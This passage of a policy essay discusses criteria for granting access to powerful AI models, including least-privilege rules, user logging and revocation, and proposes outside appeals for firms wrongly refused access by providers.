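Criteria for access can be made public without appointing a new decision-maker. Hurel proposes that governments and companies first agree on a shared vocabulary and publish what triggers a review and what a "trusted" designation requires. They would write formal standards later. She would also apply old rules of information security, such as giving people only the access their task needs and ending it when the task is done. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) suggests similar criteria for the strongest models: a legitimate need, a responsible organisation, and technical controls that identify users, record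 what they do and let the provider withdraw access.

Criteria help only if someone checks how the company applies them. Anthropic publishes detailed criteria, but a small firm that it wrongly refuses can only reapply to Anthropic. An outside reviewer could check whether Anthropic had misread a certificate or ignored a client reference. This would add little security risk because the reviewer would need the application and the criteria but not the model. OpenAI and Anthropic could agree to such reviews by contract, as companies do with arbitration, without waiting for Congress.

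An appeal like this would correct misapplied criteria but not bad criteria. It would also work poorly for the top tier, where some reasons for refusal may come from secret intelligence. In the lower tiers, a mistaken refusal could be reversed within days. Applicants would stay locked out during the appeal, so a fraudulent applicant would gain nothing by appealing. The federal programme could run alongside the appeals, paying for the clinics that can't afford the model and telling developers which threats to look for.
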